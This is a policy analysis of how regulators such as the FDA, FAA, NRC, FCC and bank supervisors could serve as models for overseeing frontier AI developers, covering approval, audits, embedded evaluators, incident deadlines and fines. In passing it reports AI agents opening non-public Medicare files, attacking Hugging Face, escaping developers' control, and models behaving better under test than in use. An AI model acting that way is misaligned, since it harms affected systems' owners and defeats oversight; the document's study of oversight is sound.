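The FCC licenses spectrum because radio transmitters using the same frequency in the same place can interfere with each other. A licence specifies the frequencies, the area and usually the power that its holder may use. Applicants must show that they are qualified and that their plans serve the public interest. When several companies want the same frequencies, the FCC usually auctions them. Bids in one auction that ended in 2021 totalled $81 billion. Spectrum licensing is a poor model for AI, because one developer's training run doesn't interfere with another's.

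The FCC's other system, equipment authorisation, fits better. A company that wants to sell a phone or Wi-Fi router sends a sample to an accredited laboratory. The laboratory measures the signals it emits and, for a phone, how much of their energy the user's body absorbs. An FCC-recognised private certification body checks the results and issues the approval. The process often takes a few weeks and costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. For many products with a lower risk of interference, the supplier can instead test the product and declare that it complies.

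The independent verification organisations (IVOs) in the FRONTIER Act would work in a similar way to FCC certifiers, except that they would often have to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, whereas an FCC certifier compares a reading with a legal limit. A certifier that depends on its clients for income has less room to favour them when it is checking a measurement against a numerical limit.

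The FCC's system is vulnerable to foreign control of the private laboratories and certifiers it relies on. In May 2025 the agency voted to bar those controlled by foreign adversaries and to make the others report who owns them. It estimated that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of the electronics sold in the United States. An AI supervisor that relies on private assessors needs to know from the start who owns them.

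The FCC also regulates products that change through software. A manufacturer must submit new test results before releasing an update that changes a software-controlled radio's frequencies, power or signal type. Minor changes that don't worsen the measured emissions require no filing. This works because a few measurements show whether the radio still complies. But a small change to an AI model can alter its behaviour in ways that the original tests didn't cover.

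### Who proposed which agency

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) argued for a federal agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. He was a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity. He thought that buyers could not judge such products, that victims would struggle to trace harm to whoever was responsible, and that some failures could kill people. The agency could also classify algorithms by how predictable they were, set performance standards and require disclosure.

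Tutt drew heavily on the FDA's history. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a medicine containing diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, without testing whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress required safety reviews before sale. Tutt wanted an AI agency to exist before a similar disaster. His main examples were algorithms that drive cars, assist surgeons or run power grids, and his agency would judge whether they were safe and effective "for their intended use". A frontier model has no single intended use, so his proposal fits a self-driving car much better.

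In 2023 Gary Marcus drew on the FDA in his Senate testimony, while Anderljung and colleagues drew on several regulated industries, including power generation, and on the Federal Select Agent Program. That program requires laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens to register, assess security risks and accept inspections. It is arguably a closer match for an unreleased AI model than any of the four agencies, because it applies to laboratories even if they never sell anything.

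The Ada Lovelace Institute made the most detailed case for copying the FDA. After interviewing 20 experts and reviewing the literature, it concluded that foundation models were at least as complex as the riskiest medical devices and more novel. It recommended that developers get approval before putting a model on the market, with outside audits as part of the process and a second approval for high-risk uses. It reasoned that approval works best after a risk can be identified but before it spreads, and it thought that point was market release for most risks from foundation models. It also wanted developers to notify regulators of large training runs. The institute acknowledged the FDA's limits, including its dependence on industry experts and its weak record on harms that affect society as a whole.

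The AI Now Institute brought together experts on the FDA and AI at about the same time and reached a more sceptical view. In its memo, the institute called an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor" and judged that the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than the models underneath them. It thought that identifying all of a model's possible harms in advance might be intractable, and suggested looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole financial system.

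According to the memo, the most valuable thing about the FDA is that it makes companies produce information, including evidence that a product works. Doctors can also decline to prescribe a drug, and insurers can refuse to pay for it, but AI has few outside bodies like these. In *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, the institute warned that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and distract from enforcing existing laws.

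The two institutes disagree partly about purpose. AI Now's objection is a strong argument against asking a supervisor to certify that a model is safe in all its uses, but a much weaker one against testing for a few catastrophic abilities before release, which most frontier proposals now involve.

By 2026 the leaders of AI companies were proposing regulators to copy. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June for an agency like the FAA with legal power to block unsafe models. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with its own emergency order, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. In July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, suggested copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices stockbrokers under government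 oversight. Developers would at first submit models to the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later have to pass its tests. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan that month.

Some people also favor copying nuclear safety regulation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends sorting AI models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and putting independent examiners inside companies. Fewer people have argued for copying the FCC.

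### Can a supervisor approve what it can't measure?

All four agencies use measures that they and the companies they regulate broadly accept. The FDA counts side effects, the FAA and NRC estimate failure rates, and the FCC measures radio signals. Frontier AI has no measures as well established. Carpenter and Ezell note that medicine has a subfield for the damage cancer drugs do to the heart, whereas nobody can list all the harms a frontier model might cause, let alone give each a probability. A model may also behave better during a test than in normal use. Carpenter and Ezell compare the problem with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. They consider the difficulty of measuring AI's risks one of the two greatest obstacles to approval regulation, along with the difficulty of enforcing it.

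*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the same point by asking what "proven safe" would mean for a model. It argues instead for voluntary testing, shared standards and quick responses to specific threats.

The summer of 2026 gave some idea of how approval works without a standard. In June the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A former White House staff member complained in *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the officials who gave permission, knew what a company had to do to get it. He or she predicted that the government would refuse every time until a standard existed. But Eastland and Cook reported in July that OpenAI had released its model after making significant changes at the government's request. Both companies still had to negotiate case by case, and both thought the government's demands were excessive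 for the problems it had identified.

One reply is that the older agencies didn't start with good measures either. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the first general US drug law, in 1906, let the government remove bad products but not block new ones. The 1938 law added a safety review, but companies still had considerable discretion over testing in 1960, according to Tutt. Congress didn't require proof that drugs worked until 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. Similarly, the government certified its first aircraft design in 1927, decades before the standard of one failure in a billion hours.

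This history shows that an agency can begin with crude tests, but the precedent is useful only where crude tests would catch the danger. A simple animal test would probably have exposed the poison in the 1937 medicine. Requiring known tests would similarly catch a careless AI developer but might miss an unfamiliar danger. The drug laws also improved largely in response to disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a society may struggle to recover from the worst AI failures.

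The Ada Lovelace Institute replies that approval itself helps to create the missing measures. The FDA often begins with a broad question, such as whether a product harms the body, and sets more specific requirements as companies bring it evidence. That is plausible for AI, but developers would have to work under an unclear standard while the supervisor learned. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports seriously considering approval regulation but puts preparation first. It calls three of its recommendations urgent and says governments should seriously pursue four more before applying approval to frontier models. The nuclear-style framework would give federal agencies only six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They could probably produce a first version for cyberattacks in that time, but loss of control is much harder to define.

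A supervisor can also base approval on things it can check, such as whether a developer has secured the model's weights, completed the tests required by law and reported all the results. The supervisor should say publicly that passing these checks shows the developer was careful but doesn't show that the model is safe.

The lack of agreed measures is a convincing reason not to make developers prove that a model is safe in general, but a weaker reason not to require specific tests for dangerous abilities. Finding such an ability is good evidence for withholding the model, though failing to find one proves much less. A supervisor could therefore stage exposure as the FDA does, letting a model that passes go first to a limited group of users and then more widely if no serious problem appears. It could use the NRC's rule on changes to decide which updates need another review, and leave anything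 with a clear numerical limit to private certifiers like the FCC's.

| | FDA (new drug) | FAA (airliner) | NRC (power reactor) | FCC (spectrum and radio devices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Human trials, then sale | Design, production and each aircraft | Construction and operation | Use of spectrum; sale of many devices |
| Who must prove it | Drug company | Manufacturer, some of whose employees act for the FAA | Applicant | Licence applicant or device supplier |
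| What the agency measures | Benefits and side effects in defined patients | Compliance with design standards; likelihood of failure | Likelihood and consequences of accidents | Interference, signal strength and energy absorbed by the body |
| Usual time | Several years of trials, then about a year of review | Five to nine years for a new type | Several years; the 2025 order sets a limit of 18 months | Often weeks for a device; longer for spectrum |
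| Main cost | Trials, at tens of millions of dollars or more | Company's own tests, up to hundreds of millions | Preparing the application, plus hourly fees | Thousands to tens of thousands for a device; up to billions for spectrum |
| Changes after approval | Advance plans for some software; new uses need approval | Design changes need approval; FAA can order repairs | Owner may make low-risk changes and must report them | New test results for significant changes to a radio's software |
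| Documented weakness | Vioxx stayed on sale for years after signs of heart risk | FAA did not fully understand the 737 MAX's software | NuScale's certification took six years | Many laboratories were in China |
| Most useful part for frontier AI | Limited exposure before wide release | Checking that the product in use matches the one tested | Sorting changes by risk; inspectors on site | Private certifiers where clear limits exist |

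## Giving the supervisor access to information

The supervisor can only sanction a breach it finds out about, and at first the developer is usually the only one who knows. A low chance of detection also makes the penalty a weaker deterrent. Suppose skipping a test saves a developer $500,000 and the fine is $1 million. If the developer puts the chance of detection at one in ten, the expected fine is only $100,000, so it still gains by skipping the test. At six in ten, the expected fine rises to $600,000, which is more than the developer saves.

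The mildest ways to raise that chance let the developer decide what the government sees, while the most intrusive put examiners inside the company.

### Frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer's published safety framework sets out which dangers it tests for, which results would concern the developer and how it would respond. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish one. The developer pays to write it, and anyone can read it for free. An attorney general can compare the company's conduct with the promises in its framework, but the framework alone does not show whether the company kept them, and the company mostly sets its own thresholds.

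Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much access to information matters. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI systems automating AI research was low, partly because the report used a staff survey with a small sample. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. For that review, METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data.

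The supervisor learns about actual failures from incident reports, which require little work from the developer and some staff time from the supervisor. The reports omit anything the company has not noticed or decides falls outside the legal definition. Under SB 53, for example, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, which excludes most near misses. In aviation, NASA collects reports of near misses through a confidential system, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

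Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has hidden or misjudged. Whistleblowing costs the government very little, but employees who speak up may lose their careers. The SEC partly makes up for this by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. But a supervisor can't rely on whistleblowers, because it hears only what employees happen to know and are willing to report.

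SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but the list doesn't include private evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, a law that relies on private evaluators should protect employees who talk to them. The FRONTIER Act would rely heavily on such evaluators, yet the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions no whistleblower protection.

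### Audits and inspections

In an audit, an outside expert compares a company's conduct with a standard. The FRONTIER Act would require two different kinds of audit. In the first, an auditor would check each year whether each large developer had followed its own framework, and the developer would publish the report with redactions. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass this audit easily.

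The very largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), which would judge whether their precautions reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Without agreed measures of the risk or the benefits, two competent IVOs could easily disagree. The IVO would at least have good information, since it could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

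The developer would pay for both, which creates a conflict of interest. METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment for risk assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models from the companies. But refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. It would be better for the supervisor to choose the auditor and charge the developer for the work.

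An inspector goes into the company's offices or computer systems and chooses what to look at, whereas in an ordinary investigation the company searches its own files and decides what answers the request. For example, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack and sued it on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). His office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court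 has ruled on the allegations. An inspector who could search the incident logs directly would not have to wait for OpenAI's answers.

But inspectors see only what they have time to read, and AI agents produce enormous records. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." A supervisor would need its own tools to search such records, funded by taxpayers or fees on developers. Surprise visits also raise constitutional questions about searches.

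### Supervision as banks know it

Teams of federal examiners, funded largely by fees on banks, work at the largest US banks all year. They read internal documents, question staff and discuss problems with managers before anything goes wrong.

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research institute, argues for treating AI developers in a similar way. It defines supervision as continuous access to a company's private information combined with discretion over how to respond. A fixed rule works only if the people who write it know what to forbid, and in frontier AI they often don't. A supervisor could watch first, pass good safety practices from one developer to another, and delay a release or demand changes only if it found something serious.

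A law would ban developers from training models above a compute threshold unless they submitted to supervision. Developers would send regular reports, and officials could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and interview employees. This would let officials learn about new abilities before a developer announced them and see how it used its own models. This access is the strongest part of the proposal, because a regulator that waited for a product launch would know little about unreleased abilities or internal use.

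Wills acknowledges the familiar risks of regulatory capture and of hackers stealing technical secrets. He also warns that the supervisor's remit may grow, that companies may not know how to comply and that officials may use their discretion arbitrarily. He thinks none of these problems is serious enough to defeat the case for supervision.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its examiners, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had the information and the authority to act, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. The public knew little of this beforehand because bank examination findings are confidential.

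Confidentiality can also hide excessive pressure from a supervisor. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, sent private letters asking more than 20 banks to pause or hold back cryptocurrency business. The letters became public only after a lawsuit. The pauses may have been prudent, but outsiders could not judge whether the agency was treating banks consistently. Suspicions of favouritism would arise even more easily with AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and all are negotiating with the White House over other matters.

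Congress could limit these drawbacks without removing the discretion. It could make the supervisor give written reasons for any demand, let the developer appeal quickly, and require that the main findings be published after a delay. An unresolved safety problem could also go automatically to more senior officials after, say, 90 days, so examiners could not leave it open indefinitely.

### What current and proposed laws require

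California's SB 53 relies mostly on what developers report and requires no outside audit. Large developers must publish frameworks and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, so a developer that investigates slowly can also report slowly. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits.

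The European Union gives officials the most direct access. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents leave doubts about compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model, including through the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the initial report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

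The FRONTIER Act would give broad access to private assessors rather than government examiners. This would save public money but leave the Under Secretary dependent on the assessors' interpretation of the evidence. A power to evaluate models directly, similar to the EU's, would let the Under Secretary's office check an assessor's conclusions when it doubted them.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

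On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, and agreed to pay it directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the developer.

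In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers office space, work laptops and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can publicly dispute the removals, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established practice.

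The tighter limits on redaction are an improvement. In a separate study that METR finished in October, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publication could help other developers speed up, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, and it is a good argument for showing the full evidence to a public supervisor that can keep it confidential.

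OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four outside groups:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks.
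- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are useful, but they fall well short of employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows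 its own safety commitments, which would be a supervisor's first task.

Even Anthropic's evaluators have only part of what Wills means by supervision. They can inspect the company and publish what they find, but they can't order it to change anything, and no law requires it to keep them.

### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

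If a law had required OpenAI to notify the Australian government within 72 hours of discovering the incident, the notice would have been due between 4 August and 3 September, depending on when in August the company found out. Australia would have heard at least a week earlier than it did, and perhaps 37 days earlier. The government could have used that time to find out which files the agent had opened and to close the gap the agent had exploited.

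A 15-day deadline would have fallen between 16 August and 15 September, depending on when OpenAI learned of the incident. If it learned before 26 August, its report on 10 September would have been up to 25 days late. If it learned on or after that date, the report would have met the deadline anyway.

European data protection law requires a short first notice within 72 hours and lets the company add details later. This addresses the usual objection to a 72-hour deadline, which is that a company may not yet understand what happened. A short first notice would have suited this case, since Australia mainly needed a warning to check its systems.

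Actual US laws might not have helped Australia even with the shorter deadline. Under SB 53, reports go to a California office that does not have to tell foreign governments, and the law's definition of losing control would exclude an incident that injured nobody. The FRONTIER Act's definition appears broader, but reports under it would go to the Commerce Department. A reporting law should therefore also require the developer to notify the owner of the affected system.

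Neither deadline would have shortened the time between June and August, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. That period lasted at least a month and possibly three. To shorten it, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents and keep the logs, and let the supervisor inspect both.

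## Setting fines and publishing violations

Once a supervisor has proved a breach, it can announce it, fine the developer or sanction the company's executives. Publicity works if customers, investors or staff care enough to leave, and a fine works if it makes the breach unprofitable. Sanctions on executives help when the company can easily afford the fine, because they put the executives' own careers at risk.

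### Publishing the developer's name

Financial supervisors publish sanctions routinely. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which covers insider dealing and market manipulation, a national supervisor must publish each sanction on its website as soon as it has informed the offender. The notice names the offender, describes the breach and mentions any appeal. It stays online for at least five years. The supervisor can delay the notice or leave out the name if publication would be disproportionate, disrupt an investigation or threaten financial stability.

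Publicity can cost a company far more than the fine. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The researchers measured the market value each company lost as the news came out, then subtracted the legal penalties and the part of the loss that corrected an inflated share price. They attributed the rest, more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties, to lost reputation.

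Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) ran a cleaner test in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They used British cases because the authorities there generally announced a case only once it was over, so investors got the news all at once. Companies that had harmed their customers or investors suffered a reputational loss nearly nine times the fine, but those that had harmed third parties suffered no such loss. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) had found something similar for US companies that broke environmental laws, whose market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties.

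Publicity has a serious weakness as a way to control frontier developers, because the victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen made with a model's help would mostly be third parties rather than customers. Some customers may even take news of a dangerous ability as a sign that the model is good.

Publicity can still influence other companies. From 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared the areas around workplaces just above and just below that cutoff. After a press release, OSHA found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. There are so few frontier developers that one announcement would reach them all, but the workplaces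 in Johnson's study also faced a real prospect of inspection.

A supervisor also has to decide when to make a case public. Naming a company during an investigation warns the public sooner but may damage a company that did nothing wrong. In 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed naming more companies at that stage, but it dropped the main part of the plan in 2025 after objections from the industry and ministers.

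US frontier AI laws do little to name violators publicly. SB 53 requires California to report on critical safety incidents each year from 2027, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a similar annual report. It also requires the Commerce Secretary to publish final halt orders, with redactions, but not the earlier provisional orders. The audit reports that large developers must publish might also force them to disclose their own breaches.

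It would be simpler for the supervisor to publish every final finding of breach. Each notice should state the developer's name, the duty it broke, the fine and whether the developer has fixed the problem, but omit details that would help an attacker.

### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that weighs costs against benefits only if:

*p × F > G*

*F* is the fine, *G* is the gain from the breach and *p* is the probability that the company ends up paying. *p* depends on proving breaches as well as detecting them. If the supervisor detects half of all breaches and can prove half of those, *p* is 25 per cent, and the fine must be more than four times the gain.

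Nobody knows what *p* is for frontier developers, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI offers a rough clue. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents it has admitted. If that is right, someone relying on public disclosures would have known of at most about a third of them. This suggests that 25 per cent is a reasonable figure for an example, but it is not an estimate of *p*, because losing control of an agent does not necessarily break a law.

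The table shows the highest fine under each law or bill for a developer that has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and stays in breach for 45 days. It also shows the gain that such a fine would deter if *p* were 25 per cent. Penalties under SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, depended on the cost of the computing used to train the model, which the table assumes was $1 billion.

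| Law or bill | Ceiling | Highest fine in the example | Deters gains below |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | $150 million |
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation | $250,000 |
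| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for later violations; only for actual harm or an imminent threat | $100 million for a first violation | $25 million |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | $45 million | $11.25 million |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of a halt order | $10 million per violation per day | $450 million | $112.5 million |
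| AI Kill Switch Act, most duties | $2 million a day | $90 million | $22.5 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, breach of an emergency order | $20 million a day | $900 million | $225 million |

The U.S. Senate text of the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill instead sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, so the same breach would cost at least $45 million.

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion skips a required assessment to release a model before a competitor, and gains $250 million, less than five days' turnover. A $45 million fine would not deter it even if the supervisor caught every offender. A $600 million fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above about 42 per cent. So with a high maximum fine, the supervisor still needs inspections and whistleblowers to detect violations.

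These figures also assume that the developer keeps the gain. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking the profit is not enough without a fine, because a company that might escape detection still expects to profit. But it reduces the fine needed for deterrence. The condition becomes *p × (F + G) > G*, so when *p* is 25 per cent the fine needs to be only three times the gain, and $600 million would deter gains of up to $200 million instead of $150 million.

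Lawmakers have tended to lower the maximum fines in these laws before enacting them. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with penalties of $10 million and $30 million, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. SB 53's $1 million ceiling is less than half an hour's turnover for the developer in the example. Modest fines may be justified for late reports, but the same ceiling applies when a developer ignores its own safety framework.

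### Counting violations

The total also depends on what counts as one violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day a violation continues is a separate violation. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which contains SB 53's penalties, bases the amount on the severity of the violation but does not specify when a continuing failure becomes a second violation. If a developer reported an incident 45 days late, the Attorney General might argue that there were 45 violations, while the company might argue that there was only one.

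Daily fines give a company a reason to end a breach. If the breach lasts long enough, they can add up to more than a fine based on a percentage of turnover. For the developer in the example, a fine of $1 million a day would take 600 days to reach the EU's $600 million ceiling. A fine of $10 million a day would take 60 days, and $20 million a day would take 30.

The penalty in California's case against OpenAI could vary widely depending on how a judge counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, Xinhua reports. Counting the 80 incidents would bring the total to $400,000, while counting each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would bring it to $3.5 million. A judge could also count misleading statements to the public. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson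 under the same law and a related one on advertising. The company was fined $1,250 for each of some 240,000 deceptive communications about its pelvic mesh implants. At $2,500 each, 20,000 violations by each defendant in the OpenAI case would total $100 million.

A designer must also check which failures can lead to a fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could face a fine for refusing access to its IVO, failing to respond to the IVO's findings or misrepresenting something important in its response. The list does not clearly include failing to fix a problem the IVO identified. A developer that honestly reported its plan to ignore a recommendation might therefore avoid a fine, unless it was also violating its own framework or a halt order. Congress could close this gap by making it a violation to miss the deadline for a required correction.

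### Choosing the amount and rewarding disclosure

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires the Homeland Security Secretary to consider several factors when setting a fine, including the gravity and duration of the violation, how much the company was to blame, its record, its good-faith efforts to comply and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. A trivial or technical violation does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The FRONTIER Act has no such list of factors, so judges would have little guidance.

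The two bills also differ in who imposes the fine. Under one, the Homeland Security Secretary could impose it after a hearing, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. In the United States, however, the company might claim a right to a jury trial. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, an attorney general has to sue for the fine.

Developers that voluntarily disclose a breach should receive a large discount on the fine. If a developer discovers its own breach and has a 25 per cent chance of having to pay a $600 million fine, its expected fine for staying silent is $150 million. It will come forward only if doing so reduces the fine below that, which requires a discount of more than 75 per cent. Such a discount barely weakens deterrence because the company's expected fine stays almost the same. The supervisor also saves the cost of an investigation and learns about the problem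 while there may still be time to fix it. The discount should shrink once an investigation has begun, or companies will wait to see whether anyone notices.

### Ability to pay and fines as a cost of business

A flat daily fine is hardest on small companies. The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting duty applies to every developer that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue. A 45-day breach could cost 90 per cent of annual turnover for a company with a turnover of $50 million, but about 0.2 per cent for the $20 billion developer. A fine based on a percentage of turnover avoids this, but a company can spend billions training a model before it has much turnover. The EU deals with that by adding the €15 million alternative. A US statute could set a similar formula and tell judges to consider ability to pay, as the FTC Act already does for some penalties.

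Whatever formula the supervisor uses to set fines, it cannot collect more than a company has. A developer close to bankruptcy may gamble on a risky release, because success could save it and failure would add little to the losses it already faces. The supervisor should watch such a company more closely instead of relying on the threat of a fine.

A rich company may treat fines as an operating cost. In July 2019 news broke that Facebook would pay the FTC $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. The fine was about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, yet its shares rose nearly 2 per cent that day. Investors had expected a large fine and seemed relieved that it was no worse.

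Paying a fine can also make people feel entitled to break the rule. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, and the number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Companies may respond differently from parents, and a much larger fine would probably have worked. But a frontier developer could come to see a $1 million penalty as the price of skipping a test.

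Actual fines are usually well below the legal maximum. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but the largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1 per cent of the company's turnover for the previous year. Fines are harder to treat as a routine expense if the supervisor raises them for repeat offences and also requires the developer to correct the breach.

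### Sanctions on executives

Facebook's 2019 settlement also required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its new privacy programme. A knowingly false certificate could have exposed him personally to civil and criminal penalties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had already required the chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to certify their financial reports. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as directors or officers of public companies. Such a ban hurts even an executive whose employer would cover a fine, but the SEC's ban does not stop anyone from running a private AI company.

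Britain goes further with banks, where each senior manager has had written responsibilities since 2016. A regulator can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the bank's supplier was prepared. TSB itself paid £48.65 million. Under a similar rule, an AI developer's head of safety could be penalised for not doing enough to check a model before release.

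Personal sanctions may discourage managers from putting their doubts in writing and good candidates from taking safety jobs. A company may also blame a compliance officer for the chief executive's decision. It is fairer to penalise whoever had the authority to stop the breach, and only if that person acted knowingly or failed to take reasonable steps.

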